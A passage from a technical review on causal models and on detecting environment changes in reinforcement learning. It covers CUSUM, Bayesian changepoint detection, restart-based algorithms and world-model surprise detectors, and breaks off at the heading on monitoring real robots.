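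A slow camera can break the independence assumption. If, between two frames, a press opens the door and the moving door sets off a lamp, the door and lamp are no longer independent given the previous state. Li and colleagues paired causal constraints with several training tasks, including redrawing the image and filling in masked parts, and found that the value of a constraint depended strongly on the task. An identifiability theorem describes the best-fitting model but doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

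### How much data is enough

The theorems so far also assume unlimited data. Lee, Jin and Aragam prove a result for finite samples in the linear case,

X = BZ, Z = AᵀZ + ν,

where Z holds d hidden variables, X holds p measurements (usually many more than d), B is the unknown mixing matrix, the non-zero entries of A are the arrows of the graph, and ν is independent noise. The data come from several environments. In each of these, an intervention holds some unknown set of variables constant.

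They show that about log d environments suffice for d variables, provided that for every pair of variables, some environment fixes the first and leaves the second free, and another does the reverse. Four environments are enough for six variables if each variable is fixed in a different pair of environments, so that each environment fixes three variables. Ten environments could serve 252 variables if each variable is fixed in a different set of five. No method can do fundamentally better, because on the order of log d interventions are necessary even when the variables are observed and the targets are known.

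The estimation has three steps:

1. Find the targets. A fixed variable contributes no variation, so the measurements in an environment with three free variables vary in only three directions. Counting the directions that different environments have in common reveals which variables each of them fixed.
2. Find the mixing matrix. For each variable, take the environments that leave it free. The only direction they all share is that variable's column of B.
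3. Find the graph. Undo the mixing in data without interventions, and compare two such datasets whose noise levels differ. An eigenvalue calculation on the two covariance matrices returns I − A up to scaling, and its non-zero entries off the diagonal are the arrows.

With n samples in total, the error in B (averaged over columns, and ignoring scale) is at most of order

√( r log(pn) / n ),

where r is the largest number of free variables in any environment. The method recovers the exact graph if the weakest arrow has a strength of at least order √( d² log(pn) / n ). Both statements hold with probability above 1 − 1/(pn). Halving the error in B thus takes roughly four times the data. Acartürk and colleagues had earlier proved a rate of n^(−1/4) for single-variable interventions, at which the same improvement takes sixteen times the data. Faint causal links are expensive to find, since an arrow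 half as strong needs about four times as many samples, and so does a scene with twice as many variables.

The noise need not be normally distributed, and the graph can have any loop-free shape, but the other assumptions are stricter. The noise in each variable must change by a different factor between the two datasets without interventions. The columns of B must not be too nearly parallel, and X must contain no measurement noise. Lee and colleagues mention experiments that switch off several genes at once as a natural application. Camera images fit less well because a linear mixture means that each variable adds a fixed pattern to the picture in proportion to its value. That may be roughly right for a dimmable lamp, but it is wrong for a swinging door, which changes position in the image. A robot would also have to hold half the scene constant while it collected each batch.

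### Correct variables, wrong predictions

A method that has recovered the right variables and the right graph may still mispredict the effect of the next action. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) gives an example with two variables, A → B. As an illustration, let A be the light in a corridor and B the light in an office with a glass wall, both measured as deviations from their usual levels. The office receives half of the corridor's variation, so B = A/2 + noise.

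| Action | Mean of A | Mean of B | Link from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | intact |
| Turn up the corridor lamp | 1 | 0.5 | intact |
| Lower the blinds, switch on an office lamp | 0 | 1 | cut |
| Flip a master switch | 1 | 1 | intact, plus 0.5 directly to B |

The learner gets linear mixtures of A and B from the first three rows. Each action in those rows intervenes on a single variable, as the identifiability theorem for this setting requires, so the learner recovers A → B up to relabelling and rescaling. When somebody then flips the master switch, the corridor light has the same distribution as it had with the corridor lamp turned up. The model therefore treats this as the same intervention on A and predicts an office mean of 0.5, but the actual mean is 1.

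One can defend the model by saying that the master switch is not an intervention on A because it also acts on B, but this requires a way to tell without consulting the model. If an action counts as an intervention on A only when B responds as the model predicts, no experiment can show that the model is wrong. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this rule every causal model that fits the passive data is valid, including one with the arrow reversed.

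They also show that the circular rule is hard to avoid. It follows from four requirements that each look harmless:

- an action that produces the same distribution as an intervention in the model counts as that intervention;
- no action counts as two interventions with different predicted results;
- whether an action counts as a given intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the modeller has listed;
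- an action that creates new dependencies between variables doesn't count as an intervention.

So anyone who wants a testable model must give up at least one of these.

One can, for example, count any action that gives A the right distribution as an intervention on A, whatever else the action does. The master switch then shows, correctly, that the model is wrong. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a model of this kind makes correct predictions if every available action alters just one of its mechanisms. A building with one master switch violates this condition. Designers can rarely check the condition, since it applies to every action anyone might take, including those absent from the training data.

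Another option is to count only the simplest way of carrying out an intervention. A study of smoking should not include people who take up running at the same time, since that is a more complicated change than smoking alone. But "simplest" is hard to define. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can stand in any of three places on the left, two of which give a reward of +1 and one −1. A model predicts that going left yields +1 with probability 2/3. This is correct if the simplest way to go left is to pick a place at random, but wrong if it is to take the shortest walk, which always ends at the place with −1.

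A different reply accepts that identification and prediction are separate problems and looks for conditions that connect them. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, describe each condition a, such as an intervention, by how it changes the log-probability of the hidden variables c relative to a baseline a₀:

log p(c | a) − log p(c | a₀).

Two models that agree on all the observed conditions also agree on a new one exactly when the equations relating their log-probability changes still hold there. For example, if in every model under consideration the change from two switches together is the sum of the changes from each one alone, then data on the separate switches determine the prediction for the pair. This guarantee depends on additivity, which is an assumption about actions nobody has tried yet.

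A causal model can mispredict the effects of actions because one of its variables combines quantities that have different effects. Jørgensen and colleagues give a stylized example in which each unit of LDL cholesterol raises a heart-disease score by 2 and each unit of HDL cholesterol lowers it by 1, but the model includes only total cholesterol. In passive data, the score rises by 0.5 per unit of total cholesterol. A drug that adds one unit of LDL raises the score by 2, while a drug that adds one unit of HDL lowers it by 1. They show that no model with an arrow between total cholesterol and the score, in either direction, correctly predicts the effects of such actions. A robot that learned a single variable for two doors would have the same problem.

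An agent's own actions are somewhat easier to handle than this suggests, because the agent can list them and try each one during training. BISCUIT takes the action as an input, so it could learn that the master switch affects both lights. It would still struggle with the office light, which has three mechanisms in the table, because BISCUIT allows only two. The agent has no such list of what other people do to the building. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that, without an explicit account of which actions count as which interventions, it is unclear how a causal model could predict an action's effect before anyone has observed the system under that action.

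## Statistical tests for when a change has happened

An agent that has tried an action many times can predict the result well, but it still has to notice when its predictions stop holding. Suppose an old button in the corridor opens the door on 95 per cent of presses. If the robot raised an alarm after every failure, it would catch a broken button quickly, but most of its alarms would be false. If it waited for ten failures in a row, it would almost never raise a false alarm. But if the button started to fail half the time, the robot would need about 2,000 presses, on average, to see ten failures in a row.

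Every detector has to trade delay against false alarms in this way. Write C for the change point and Γ for the step at which the alarm goes off. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, define the two quantities as

worst-case delay = the largest value, over all c, of E[Γ − C | Γ ≥ C, C = c],

false alarm rate = 1 / E[Γ | no change ever happens].

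A false alarm rate of 0.002 thus means the first false alarm comes after 500 steps on average. The designer sets a ceiling α on this rate and looks for the detector with the shortest delay. The definition uses the worst case because no single detector has the shortest delay for every possible change point, as *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) explains.

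### The CUSUM test

The standard solution is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". It assumes that the designer knows how observations behave before the change and how they will behave after it. Each new observation xₜ then gets a score, the log-likelihood ratio

Lₜ = log( P_new(xₜ) / P_old(xₜ) ),

which is positive if the observation is more probable under the new behaviour. On average the score is negative before the change and positive afterwards.

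If the change happened at step k, the evidence for it is the sum of the scores from k to the present. The agent doesn't know k, so it takes the largest such sum over all possible values of k. It can do this without storing the past. Either the best starting point so far remains the best, in which case the new score is added to its sum, or the sum has fallen below zero and the count starts again from there:

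Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Lₜ), W₀ = 0.

The alarm goes off when Wₜ first exceeds a threshold h. Without the floor at zero, 1,000 presses of a healthy button would push the sum to about −495, and if the button then became faulty, it would take about 600 more presses just to bring the sum back to zero.

The statistician E. S. Page introduced CUSUM in 1954. It improved on control charts that judged each observation by itself and so wasted the evidence in earlier ones. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, note that Page arrived at the procedure heuristically and that the proofs of its optimality came later. Gary Lorden supplied the first in 1971. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, this was also the first theory to treat the change point as an unknown number that need not be random. Lorden showed that the choice

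h = |log α|

keeps the false alarm rate at or below α, and that as α approaches zero no other test has a shorter worst-case delay to first order. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion, for any α. In 1998 Tze Leung Lai proved a matching lower bound for the milder measure of delay defined above, and extended the theory to observations that depend on one another. The delay is approximately

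|log α| / KL(new, old),

where KL(new, old) is the average score per observation after the change. The formula divides the height of the threshold by the average speed at which W climbs towards it.

### The button, press by press

Suppose the success rate of the old button falls from 0.95 to 0.5. A failure now has probability 0.5 instead of 0.05, so it adds log(0.5/0.05) = 2.30 to W. A success subtracts log(0.95/0.5) = 0.64. With α = 0.002, the threshold is 6.21.

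Starting from zero, three straight failures bring W to 6.91 and raise the alarm. A healthy button fails on all three of a given three presses only once in 8,000 times. The failures need not be consecutive. The sequence failure, failure, success, failure brings W to 2.30, 4.61, 3.96 and 6.27, so the alarm comes on the fourth press. If the door sticks only once, four successes return W to zero.

The same calculation for a fall to 0.9 gives a very different result:

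| | Fall to 0.5 | Fall to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| A failure adds | 2.30 | 0.69 |
| A success subtracts | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Average gain per press after the change, KL(new, old) | 0.83 | 0.021 |
| Straight failures needed from zero | 3 | 9 |
| Approximate delay, in presses | 7.5 | 300 |

The second fall is a ninth the size of the first, but detecting it takes about 40 times as long. At ten presses a day, the robot would need a month to notice that its button had become twice as likely to fail. Detecting a fall to 0.94 would take more than 6,000 presses.

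Reducing false alarms adds little delay by comparison. Making them ten times rarer raises h by 2.30, which adds about 3 presses to the delay for the large fall and about 110 for the small one. Xie and colleagues illustrate the effect of lowering the threshold with a simulated stream of noisy measurements whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at step 500. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the change after 60 samples. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner but would also have caused a false alarm at step 112.

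### Estimating the time since the last change

CUSUM returns only an alarm, but an agent deciding which old records to keep would also benefit from knowing when the change happened and how certain that estimate is. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007), by Adams and MacKay, provides both by tracking the run length rₜ, the number of steps since the last change. At each step the run length grows by one or drops to zero. The designer chooses the probability of a drop, called the hazard, and a prior over the behaviour that could follow a change.

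The method keeps a probability for every possible run length. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) writes the update as

P(rₜ, x₁…xₜ) = Σ P(xₜ | rₜ, x₁…xₜ₋₁) · P(rₜ | rₜ₋₁) · P(rₜ₋₁, x₁…xₜ₋₁),

with the sum over all previous run lengths rₜ₋₁. The first factor is how well the data from the current run predict the new observation, the second comes from the hazard, and the third is the result of the previous step. Dividing by the total turns the results into probabilities.

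For the button, suppose the hazard is 1 in 500 and every new success rate is equally likely after a change. The robot has seen 95 successes in 100 presses and, for simplicity, is sure that they belong to a single run. The next press then fails with probability 6/102, or about 0.06, if the old run continues, and 0.5 if a new one begins. If the next four presses all fail, the probability that a change has occurred rises to 2 per cent after the first failure, 15 per cent after the second, 64 per cent after the third and 94 per cent after the fourth. After the third failure, the robot assigns a probability of 59 per cent to a change that began with the first. Unlike CUSUM, the method does not require the new success rate, 0.5 here, to be specified in advance.

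The list of possible run lengths grows by one at every step. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) describes how Adams and MacKay discard run lengths whose probability has become very small. The basic method also assumes that observations between two changes are independent and follow one distribution, which is rarely true when an agent moves around.

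### A restarted detector for Markov decision processes

*Restarted Bayesian Online Change-Point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines, 2023) adapts the method to agents by running a separate detector for every state-action pair. Each detector receives only the next states that follow its own pair, so a change in where the agent spends its time doesn't look like a change in the environment.

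A detector keeps one forecaster for each possible starting time since the last restart. Each forecaster predicts the next state from the counts since it started, and loses weight whenever it gives the actual outcome a low probability. New forecasters start with a lower weight. The detector signals a change when any later forecaster outweighs the one that started at the restart, which means that recent data alone now predict better than all the data since the restart.

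With a suitable handicap, the probability of any false alarm during a stable period is at most δ. If the stable period before the change was long, the delay is of order log(1/δ) / KL(new, old), and Alami and colleagues prove that no detector with equally few false alarms can improve on this order. They combine the detector with UCRL2, a learning algorithm that plans with the most favourable model its data allow. For S states, A actions, K changes and T steps, the regret is at most of order

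D · S · √( A T K log(T/δ) ) + K log(K/δ) / min KL,

where D is the largest average number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. The first term is the cost of relearning after each change, and the second is the cost of late detection, which the smallest change dominates.

In synthetic environments with randomly placed changes, the combined algorithm earned almost as much reward as a version of UCRL2 that knew the change points in advance. Alami and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm favours large changes. It also discards the records for every state and action when any one detector signals, so if an electrician rewired one button, the robot would have to relearn the whole building. Detection can also be delayed, because a detector gets a new observation only when the agent takes the relevant action in the relevant state, and the regret bound has no term for how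 rarely this may happen.

### Testing a finished record

*Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) presents a test for determining which part of an existing dataset still applies. Its motivating example is a study of medical interns who received phone prompts to move more. The prompts may work at first but become an annoyance later.

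The test looks for changes in the optimal Q-function, which gives the expected long-run reward of taking an action in a state and choosing the best actions from then on. This function determines the best policy, so the test ignores some changes that have no bearing on decisions, such as a different mix of starting states or a different way of choosing actions during data collection. It can still react to others, such as an equal increase in every reward, which changes the Q-function but not the best policy.

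The procedure has four steps:

1. For each candidate change point u, estimate the Q-function once from the data before u and once from the data after it.
2. Measure the difference between the two estimates, either as an average over the observed states and actions or as a maximum. Reduce the weight of candidates near the ends of the record, where one of the estimates rests on little data.
3. Take the largest weighted difference over all candidates.
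4. Compare it with the differences that random noise alone would produce, which a simulation based on the same data (a bootstrap) supplies.

To find the latest change, Li and colleagues apply the test to windows that reach further and further back from the present until the test rejects stationarity. The agent then learns its policy only from data after that point.

The simulations used samples of 25 or 100 people, each with a record of 100 time points and a change at the 50th. All versions of the test kept false rejections near the intended 5 per cent. They detected the change more often with more people and with windows that contained more data from before the change. Gradual changes were harder to detect than abrupt ones, and with 25 people the estimated dates were also more scattered.

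A second set of simulations continued for another 200 time points, with a change every 50 on average. Policies learned only from data after the detected change earned far more reward than policies learned from all the data, and about as much as policies that used the true change points. They also did at least as well as a method that gives recent data more weight. In the interns' data, Li and colleagues estimate a gain of about 100 steps per person per day in some medical specialties. All these results rely on many people sharing the same change point, and a single robot has only one record.

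### When the new behaviour is unknown

The calculation for the button assumed that the robot knew the new success rate. If the robot tunes CUSUM for a fall to 0.5 and the rate actually falls to 0.9, the average score per press is 0.1 × 2.30 − 0.9 × 0.64 = −0.35. W then keeps returning to zero, and only an unlucky run of failures will raise the alarm. The same happens for any new success rate above about 0.78. Tuning for the small fall is safer because it still detects a drop to 0.5, although this takes about 20 presses instead of 7.5. Neither version can detect a repair to the button, because a success always lowers W.

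Xie and colleagues describe two remedies. The generalized likelihood ratio test tries every possible new distribution and every starting point, and keeps the best fit. After three straight failures, the best-fitting success rate is zero, which gives a score of 8.99 instead of 6.91. This wider search makes high scores more likely by chance, so the threshold must rise too. The other remedy averages over the possible distributions with weights chosen in advance. In general, neither test has a simple running update, so in practice the search covers only a recent window.

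### Dependent data and a changing policy

An agent's observations are also not independent draws. Lai's extension handles this by scoring each observation given everything that came before it. If the average score after the change settles at a positive value I, then CUSUM remains optimal to first order, with a delay of |log α| / I. For an agent that observes the full state, the relevant past is just the current state and action, so the score becomes

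Lₜ = log( P_new(s′, r | s, a) / P_old(s′, r | s, a) ).

Alegre and colleagues use this form in MBCD, an algorithm that applies a version of CUSUM to choose among a library of policies. Conditioning on the state and action also prevents false alarms caused by the agent's own learning. For example, a robot that has found a new route sees different rooms, and a detector that monitored raw camera images would wrongly report a change in the building.

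The correction works only if the state contains everything relevant. Suppose damp air makes the door stick for three presses at a time, and the robot doesn't record humidity. The overall failure rate can still be 5 per cent, but the failures come in runs of three, about once every 60 presses. Each run triggers the alarm, so false alarms come about every 60 presses instead of at least 500 presses apart, as calculated.

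### Changes the agent never encounters

All of these tests need data that the change affects. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call a change dormant if the agent's current policy would produce exactly the same distribution of observations with or without it. For example, a robot arm may lose strength in a joint that its current task hardly uses but its next task depends on. KL(new, old) is zero for everything the robot observes, so the expected delay is infinite however good the detector is. Only a deliberate test movement can reveal the fault. Nguyen and Huynh give their agent a limited budget for such test actions before it learns its next task. The agent chooses the ones it expects to reduce future losses most per unit of budget.

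Improvements elsewhere, such as a door that no longer needs its key, are just as invisible. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) studies them in bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. The agent can find improvements by occasionally trying the alternatives, but it loses reward by doing so while nothing has changed. A robot that tries the detour on every fiftieth delivery loses little, but it may take fifty deliveries to discover that the detour has become faster. For a family of problems with one hidden improvement, the paper works out the best achievable balance between the reward lost by trying alternatives and the reward lost by discovering the improvement late.

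The algorithm in *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) builds such checks into reinforcement learning. It runs on top of any standard learning algorithm and takes over at regular intervals for an episode of random actions. It uses this data only to test for changes in rewards and transitions, and it restarts the learner when a test detects one. With S states, A actions and N changes over T episodes of H steps, its regret is of order √(S A H³ N T), up to logarithmic factors. Gerogiannis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this order.

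The guarantee requires that random actions reach every state with probability at least p, and that changes are far enough apart to collect enough data for the tests. These gaps may need to be very long, because collecting n samples of one action in one state takes roughly A n / (p α) episodes, where α now stands for the fraction of episodes spent on probing. With four actions, p = 0.05 and one probing episode in twenty, the eight or so presses that revealed the faulty button would take about 12,800 episodes.

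In ten simulated benchmarks of 50,000 episodes each, DARLING earned more reward than all its competitors when changes were abrupt, and it still performed well under gradual drift. Gerogiannis and colleagues point out that almost all the experiments broke the theorem's assumptions, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from detection. In an environment with 25 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, their formula would at first schedule one probing episode in about 1,650, whereas the harshest experiments had a change every 76 episodes on average. The detection tests can hardly have caught most of those changes, so the learning algorithm inside the wrapper may account for part of the advantage.

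### Learning without locating every change

Gradual drift has no change point to find. If the button loses a little reliability every month, a robot that keeps updating its baseline from recent presses always compares two nearly equal success rates, and the delay formula shows that such small differences take a long time to detect. Theorists therefore often describe drift by a variation budget, which *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines as the total change in rewards and transitions from episode to episode.

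Simple methods for handling drift discount old data, use only a recent window, or restart on a fixed schedule, without trying to detect changes. The designer has to guess the pace of change in advance, because a short window discards good data in stable periods and a long one retains outdated data after a change. Alami and colleagues report that, in theory, the regret of earlier sliding-window methods grows as T^(2/3) or T^(3/4), compared with T^(1/2) for their restart method. Over a million steps, ignoring other factors, T^(2/3) is ten times T^(1/2).

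*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021) seemed to remove the need to guess how much the environment varies. Its algorithm, MASTER, restarts the learner when it loses more reward than its guarantee for a stable environment allows, rather than testing whether the environment has changed. The paper claimed optimal regret for both abrupt changes and drift without knowing the amount of variation.

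Later work has undermined that claim. Gerogiannis (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, proved that MASTER's check never triggers over horizons of practical length, so the algorithm behaves much like one that restarts at random. In simulated bandit problems, methods based on change detection did consistently better. The DARLING paper calculates that, in the tabular setting, MASTER would need at least 10¹⁹ episodes before its check could trigger. It also reports an error in the proof. MASTER uses coin flips to schedule its copies of the learner, and the proof conditions on an event that changes the odds of those flips but still uses the original odds. Gerogiannis and colleagues know of no way to repair this, so the regret bound has no valid proof.

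*The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) notes that regret guarantees for detection-based methods usually assume that each change is detectable. It studies online learning with several changes without that assumption.

*On Non-Stationary Dynamic Pricing* (2026) shows that restarting on lost reward can still work in a narrower setting. The paper notes that finding every change point is either ill-posed or statistically impossible under smooth drift or frequent small changes. Its pricing algorithm periodically experiments with prices and compares the results with its reference model of demand. It restarts only if the model is wrong enough to lose substantial revenue, so it can leave small changes undetected. Its regret matches the theoretical lower bound up to logarithmic factors, both for a given number of stable periods and for a given variation budget. Without needing a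 list of change points, the proof shows that a restart cannot occur while demand is stable, so there cannot be more restarts than stable periods.

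## Detecting change from a world model's prediction errors

CUSUM and similar tests need the probability of each observation under the old behaviour. A button's known success rate gives this probability directly, but nobody can write down the probability of the next camera image. A learned world model already makes a prediction at every step, so the agent only needs to compare that prediction with what it observes. A lasting rise in prediction error may mean that the environment has changed.

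### Surprise in a Dreamer-type model

Zollicoffer and colleagues build their detector on DreamerV2, an agent that learns a world model from images and trains its policy on sequences that the model generates. The model represents the present with a summary h of earlier scenes and actions and a code z for the current scene, which consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each.

The model estimates z twice at every step. Before it receives the new image x, it predicts z from the history alone, which gives the distribution p(z | h). With the image, it produces a better-informed estimate, p(z | h, x). The divergence between the two,

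KL[ p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h) ],

measures how much the image changed the estimate. Researchers call this quantity Bayesian surprise. DreamerV2 already minimizes it during training, so it should be small in a familiar environment.

Suppose that z records only whether the corridor door is open. After a press, the history alone gives a probability of 0.95 that the door is open. If the image then shows an open door and the estimate rises to 0.99, the surprise is 0.02. If the image shows a closed door and the estimate falls to 0.01, the surprise is 2.91. A designer could set an alarm threshold between these two values, but choosing it well requires some idea of what changes to expect.

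### A threshold computed by the model

Zollicoffer and colleagues compute the threshold afresh at every step from the model itself. Write h₀ for an empty history. The agent flags a change whenever this inequality fails:

KL[ p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h) ] ≤ KL[ p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀) ] − KL[ p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀, x) ].

Each divergence compares the full estimate with one that lacks some of the information:

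- p(z | h) lacks the image, so the left-hand side is the surprise.
- p(z | h₀) lacks both image and history, so its divergence shows how far a blind guess is from the full estimate.
- p(z | h₀, x) lacks the history, so its divergence shows how far off the model is when it has only the image.

The right-hand side, the average of log( p(z | h₀, x) / p(z | h₀) ) under the full estimate, therefore measures how much the image alone improves on a blind guess. In a familiar environment, training has pushed the surprise towards zero while the image still carries plenty of information, so the inequality should hold. In MiniGrid, a family of simple grid worlds, the inequality fails early in training, so the detector flags everything as new until the model has learned to predict.

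A change can break the inequality in two ways, as some invented numbers for the corridor show:

| | Door opens | Door stays closed | Door opens, but has new paint |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(open), history and image | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| P(open), history only | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| P(open), image only | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| P(open), blind guess | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Surprise (left-hand side) | 0.02 | 2.91 | 0.02 |
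| Threshold (right-hand side) | 0.63 | 0.63 | −1.39 |

When the door stays closed, the surprise exceeds the threshold. With the new paint, the surprise stays low, but the model now does worse using the image alone than it would with a blind guess. This makes the threshold negative, and the surprise must still exceed it because a divergence is never negative.

The bound's guarantee assumes a correct model whose surprise has reached exactly zero. KL divergence is also not a true distance, and Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that this alone might make the inequality fail. In the corridor example, a button that normally fails on one press in 20 would trigger a flag at every failure, because the bound uses only a single step. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises online detectors in general for relying on individual scores instead of the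 full history of scores.

### Results in games and simulated robots

Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents on MiniGrid, Atari games and the simulated robots of the DeepMind Control suite. They then froze each agent and ran it for 300 episodes in each changed version of its environment.

Their main comparison is with RIQN (recurrent implicit quantile network), which Danesh and Fern (2021) introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*. A network with memory predicts a distribution over the next value of each feature of the observation. Five such models draw eight samples each. The anomaly score is the average gap between the samples and the actual value, and CUSUM accumulates the scores. In Danesh and Fern's own tests, about 10 per cent of ordinary time steps raised a false alarm, and changes in dynamics were harder to detect than faulty sensors.

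The bound's false positive rate was at most 0.01 in every unchanged environment. RIQN's rate averaged 0.28 in DeepMind Control and 0.31 in Atari, although Zollicoffer and colleagues had tuned its settings for each environment. The table gives some results for changed environments. AUC is the probability that a step affected by the change scores higher than an ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Change | Delay in steps, bound | Delay in steps, RIQN | AUC, bound | AUC, RIQN |
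|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars become invisible | ≤ 0.01 | 2.9 | ≥ 0.99 | 0.94 |
| MiniGrid: movement controls reversed | ≤ 0.01 | 2.3 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Walker: much longer thighs | ≤ 0.01 | 7.8 | ≥ 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Boxing: one arm disabled | 52.6 | 347.5 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Cart-pole: heavier pole | 51.9 | 6.2 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Quadruped: stronger damping in the joints | 112.9 | 103.0 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

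The bound detects many changes at the first affected step. RIQN is much faster than the bound on the cart-pole, but its false positive rate there reached 68 per cent, and a detector that raises alarms that often will usually raise one soon after a change. False alarms don't explain the whole difference, however, because RIQN's AUC is also higher on the cart-pole. Neither method does better than chance on Quadruped damping, possibly because the extra damping barely alters what the camera shows from one frame to the next, so each step provides almost no evidence.

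The approach also works with other kinds of world model, at least in Freeway. With a transformer-based model, the detection delays were 3 to 13 steps. A diffusion model generates images directly and has no code z, so Zollicoffer and colleagues compared the predicted image with the updated one. That version detected all three changes almost at once, but it needs a threshold set by hand.

### Surprise where nothing has changed

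A world model that learns alongside a policy is trained only on the states the policy visits. In one MiniGrid task, the agent always starts on the left, goes through a door and reaches a goal on the right. Looking back brings no reward, so the policy soon stops doing it, and the model gets very few images of the door from the far side.

Zollicoffer and colleagues then disabled the goal, so that reaching it no longer ended the task, and counted only transitions involving this fake goal as truly new. The bound's accuracy was 0.49. It often flagged views around the open door, which had been possible all along but were missing from the model's experience. When training started from both sides of the door, the bound's accuracy rose to 0.91, compared with 0.21 for RIQN.

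The flags were right in that the model was wrong about those views. But an agent should respond differently to an unexplored area than to a change. If part of the building is unexplored, the agent's old records are still good and it only needs more of them, whereas after a change some of the old records are misleading. Training from both sides solved the problem in this test because the designers knew which view was missing.

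### Chance, inexperience and change

Even a model with plenty of experience makes wrong predictions when outcomes are random. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from this randomness and can't be removed by any amount of data, while epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty that more data would reduce.

A detector can allow for chance by comparing the outcome with a range of predictions. PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model) trains several networks, draws possible next states from each, and scores the actual state only by its distance from the nearest draw. An outcome that is fairly likely under the networks' predictions therefore gets a low score. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of change in a simulated lunar lander, and PEDM had the best average AUC, 0.87.

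PEDM's alarms were nevertheless late. Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score in a held-out set of ordinary flights, and the average delay was 272 steps out of a possible 334. For the hardest change, which affected only the main engine, the best AUC was 0.64, and PEDM never raised an alarm.

Accumulating evidence over time also helps distinguish real change from chance. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) applies CUSUM to the surprise term in DreamerV3's training loss. This loss drifts even in a stable environment because the agent is still learning, so the test compares each new value with the mean and spread of the last 100. When gravity doubled for a simulated walking robot, the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames later in three runs, with no earlier false alarms. A moving baseline like this would also adjust to slow wear, so the test could miss it.

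Yang also tested the surprise at each new step and found it too weak and noisy to use. This is hard to reconcile with the near-immediate detections in Atari and MiniGrid, although the agents there had stopped learning and many of the changes altered the image right away.

An ensemble can help estimate where a model has had too little training data. When several copies of a model are trained from different starting weights, their predictions tend to agree where data were plentiful and disagree where data were scarce. For example, the copies would probably disagree about the far side of the MiniGrid door. Several planning methods treat this disagreement as a sign that the model is unreliable.

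Disagreement between predictors is a poor detector of changed dynamics. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested it with three predictors that share a frozen image encoder, in a simulated task where an arm pushes a T-shaped block. They compared 200 runs with and without each change. On a slippery floor, the error in the block's predicted position rose by a factor of 2.8 and surprise (here the plain prediction error) doubled, but disagreement fell by 23 per cent. An alarm based on disagreement went off in 2 per cent of these runs, compared with 5 per cent when nothing had changed. Disagreement rose most, by 13 per cent, when a change in lighting did not affect the physics.

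All three predictors had trained on the same floor, so they made the same mistake with the same confidence. They had also learned to ignore how the block moves between frames. Replacing the earlier frames with copies of the current one changed the prediction error by a few per cent at most. On the ordinary floor the block moves only while the arm pushes it, so its past motion is largely redundant. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more varied ensemble would not help, because the predictors ignore the motion that shows the floor is slippery. Training with several levels of friction probably would help, but the next change might affect something else that was constant in training.

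This blind spot could help with the fake-goal problem. High surprise would point to inexperience if disagreement is also high, and to chance or a change if disagreement is low. Repeated trials can separate chance from change. The slippery floor fits this pattern, but the evidence comes from one task and networks trained for only about 5 per cent of the usual steps.

### Changes that alter only the image

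Under Zollicoffer and colleagues' definition, cars in Freeway that turn black and cars that freeze both count as novelties. An agent that has to cross the road needs to tell these changes apart, but it can't do so from the amount of surprise.

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, show that the size of a prediction error can be badly misleading. They rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap, and in each case had it either stop at platform height or keep falling. V-JEPA 2, a large video model that predicts compressed representations of future frames, had a higher average error when the ball stopped, whether or not there was a platform. Its average error was therefore lower when the ball fell through a solid platform than when it landed on one. An error threshold fitted on separate scenes flagged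 about 69 per cent of the physically possible clips, including every normal landing.

In other clips, shifting the colours throughout lowered the prediction error, and repeating a single frame raised it. Hristov and colleagues also tested models that take the agent's action as an input. Supplying the wrong action raised these models' error, as it should, but changing the colours also raised it.

*No Gaussian Required* (2026) reports more favourable results. On essentially every clip, its action-conditioned models had errors 10 to 1,000 times the normal level on physically impossible transitions. Part of the difference comes from how the paper measures error. It divides the error on each altered clip by the error on the same clip without the alteration. A robot at work has no unaltered copy for comparison, so it has to rely on a threshold chosen beforehand, as in the test with the falling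 ball.

A large prediction error is only a weak sign that a plan will fail. In *stable-worldmodel* (2026), errors grew as conditions moved further from the training data, but the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped.

### Monitoring real robots

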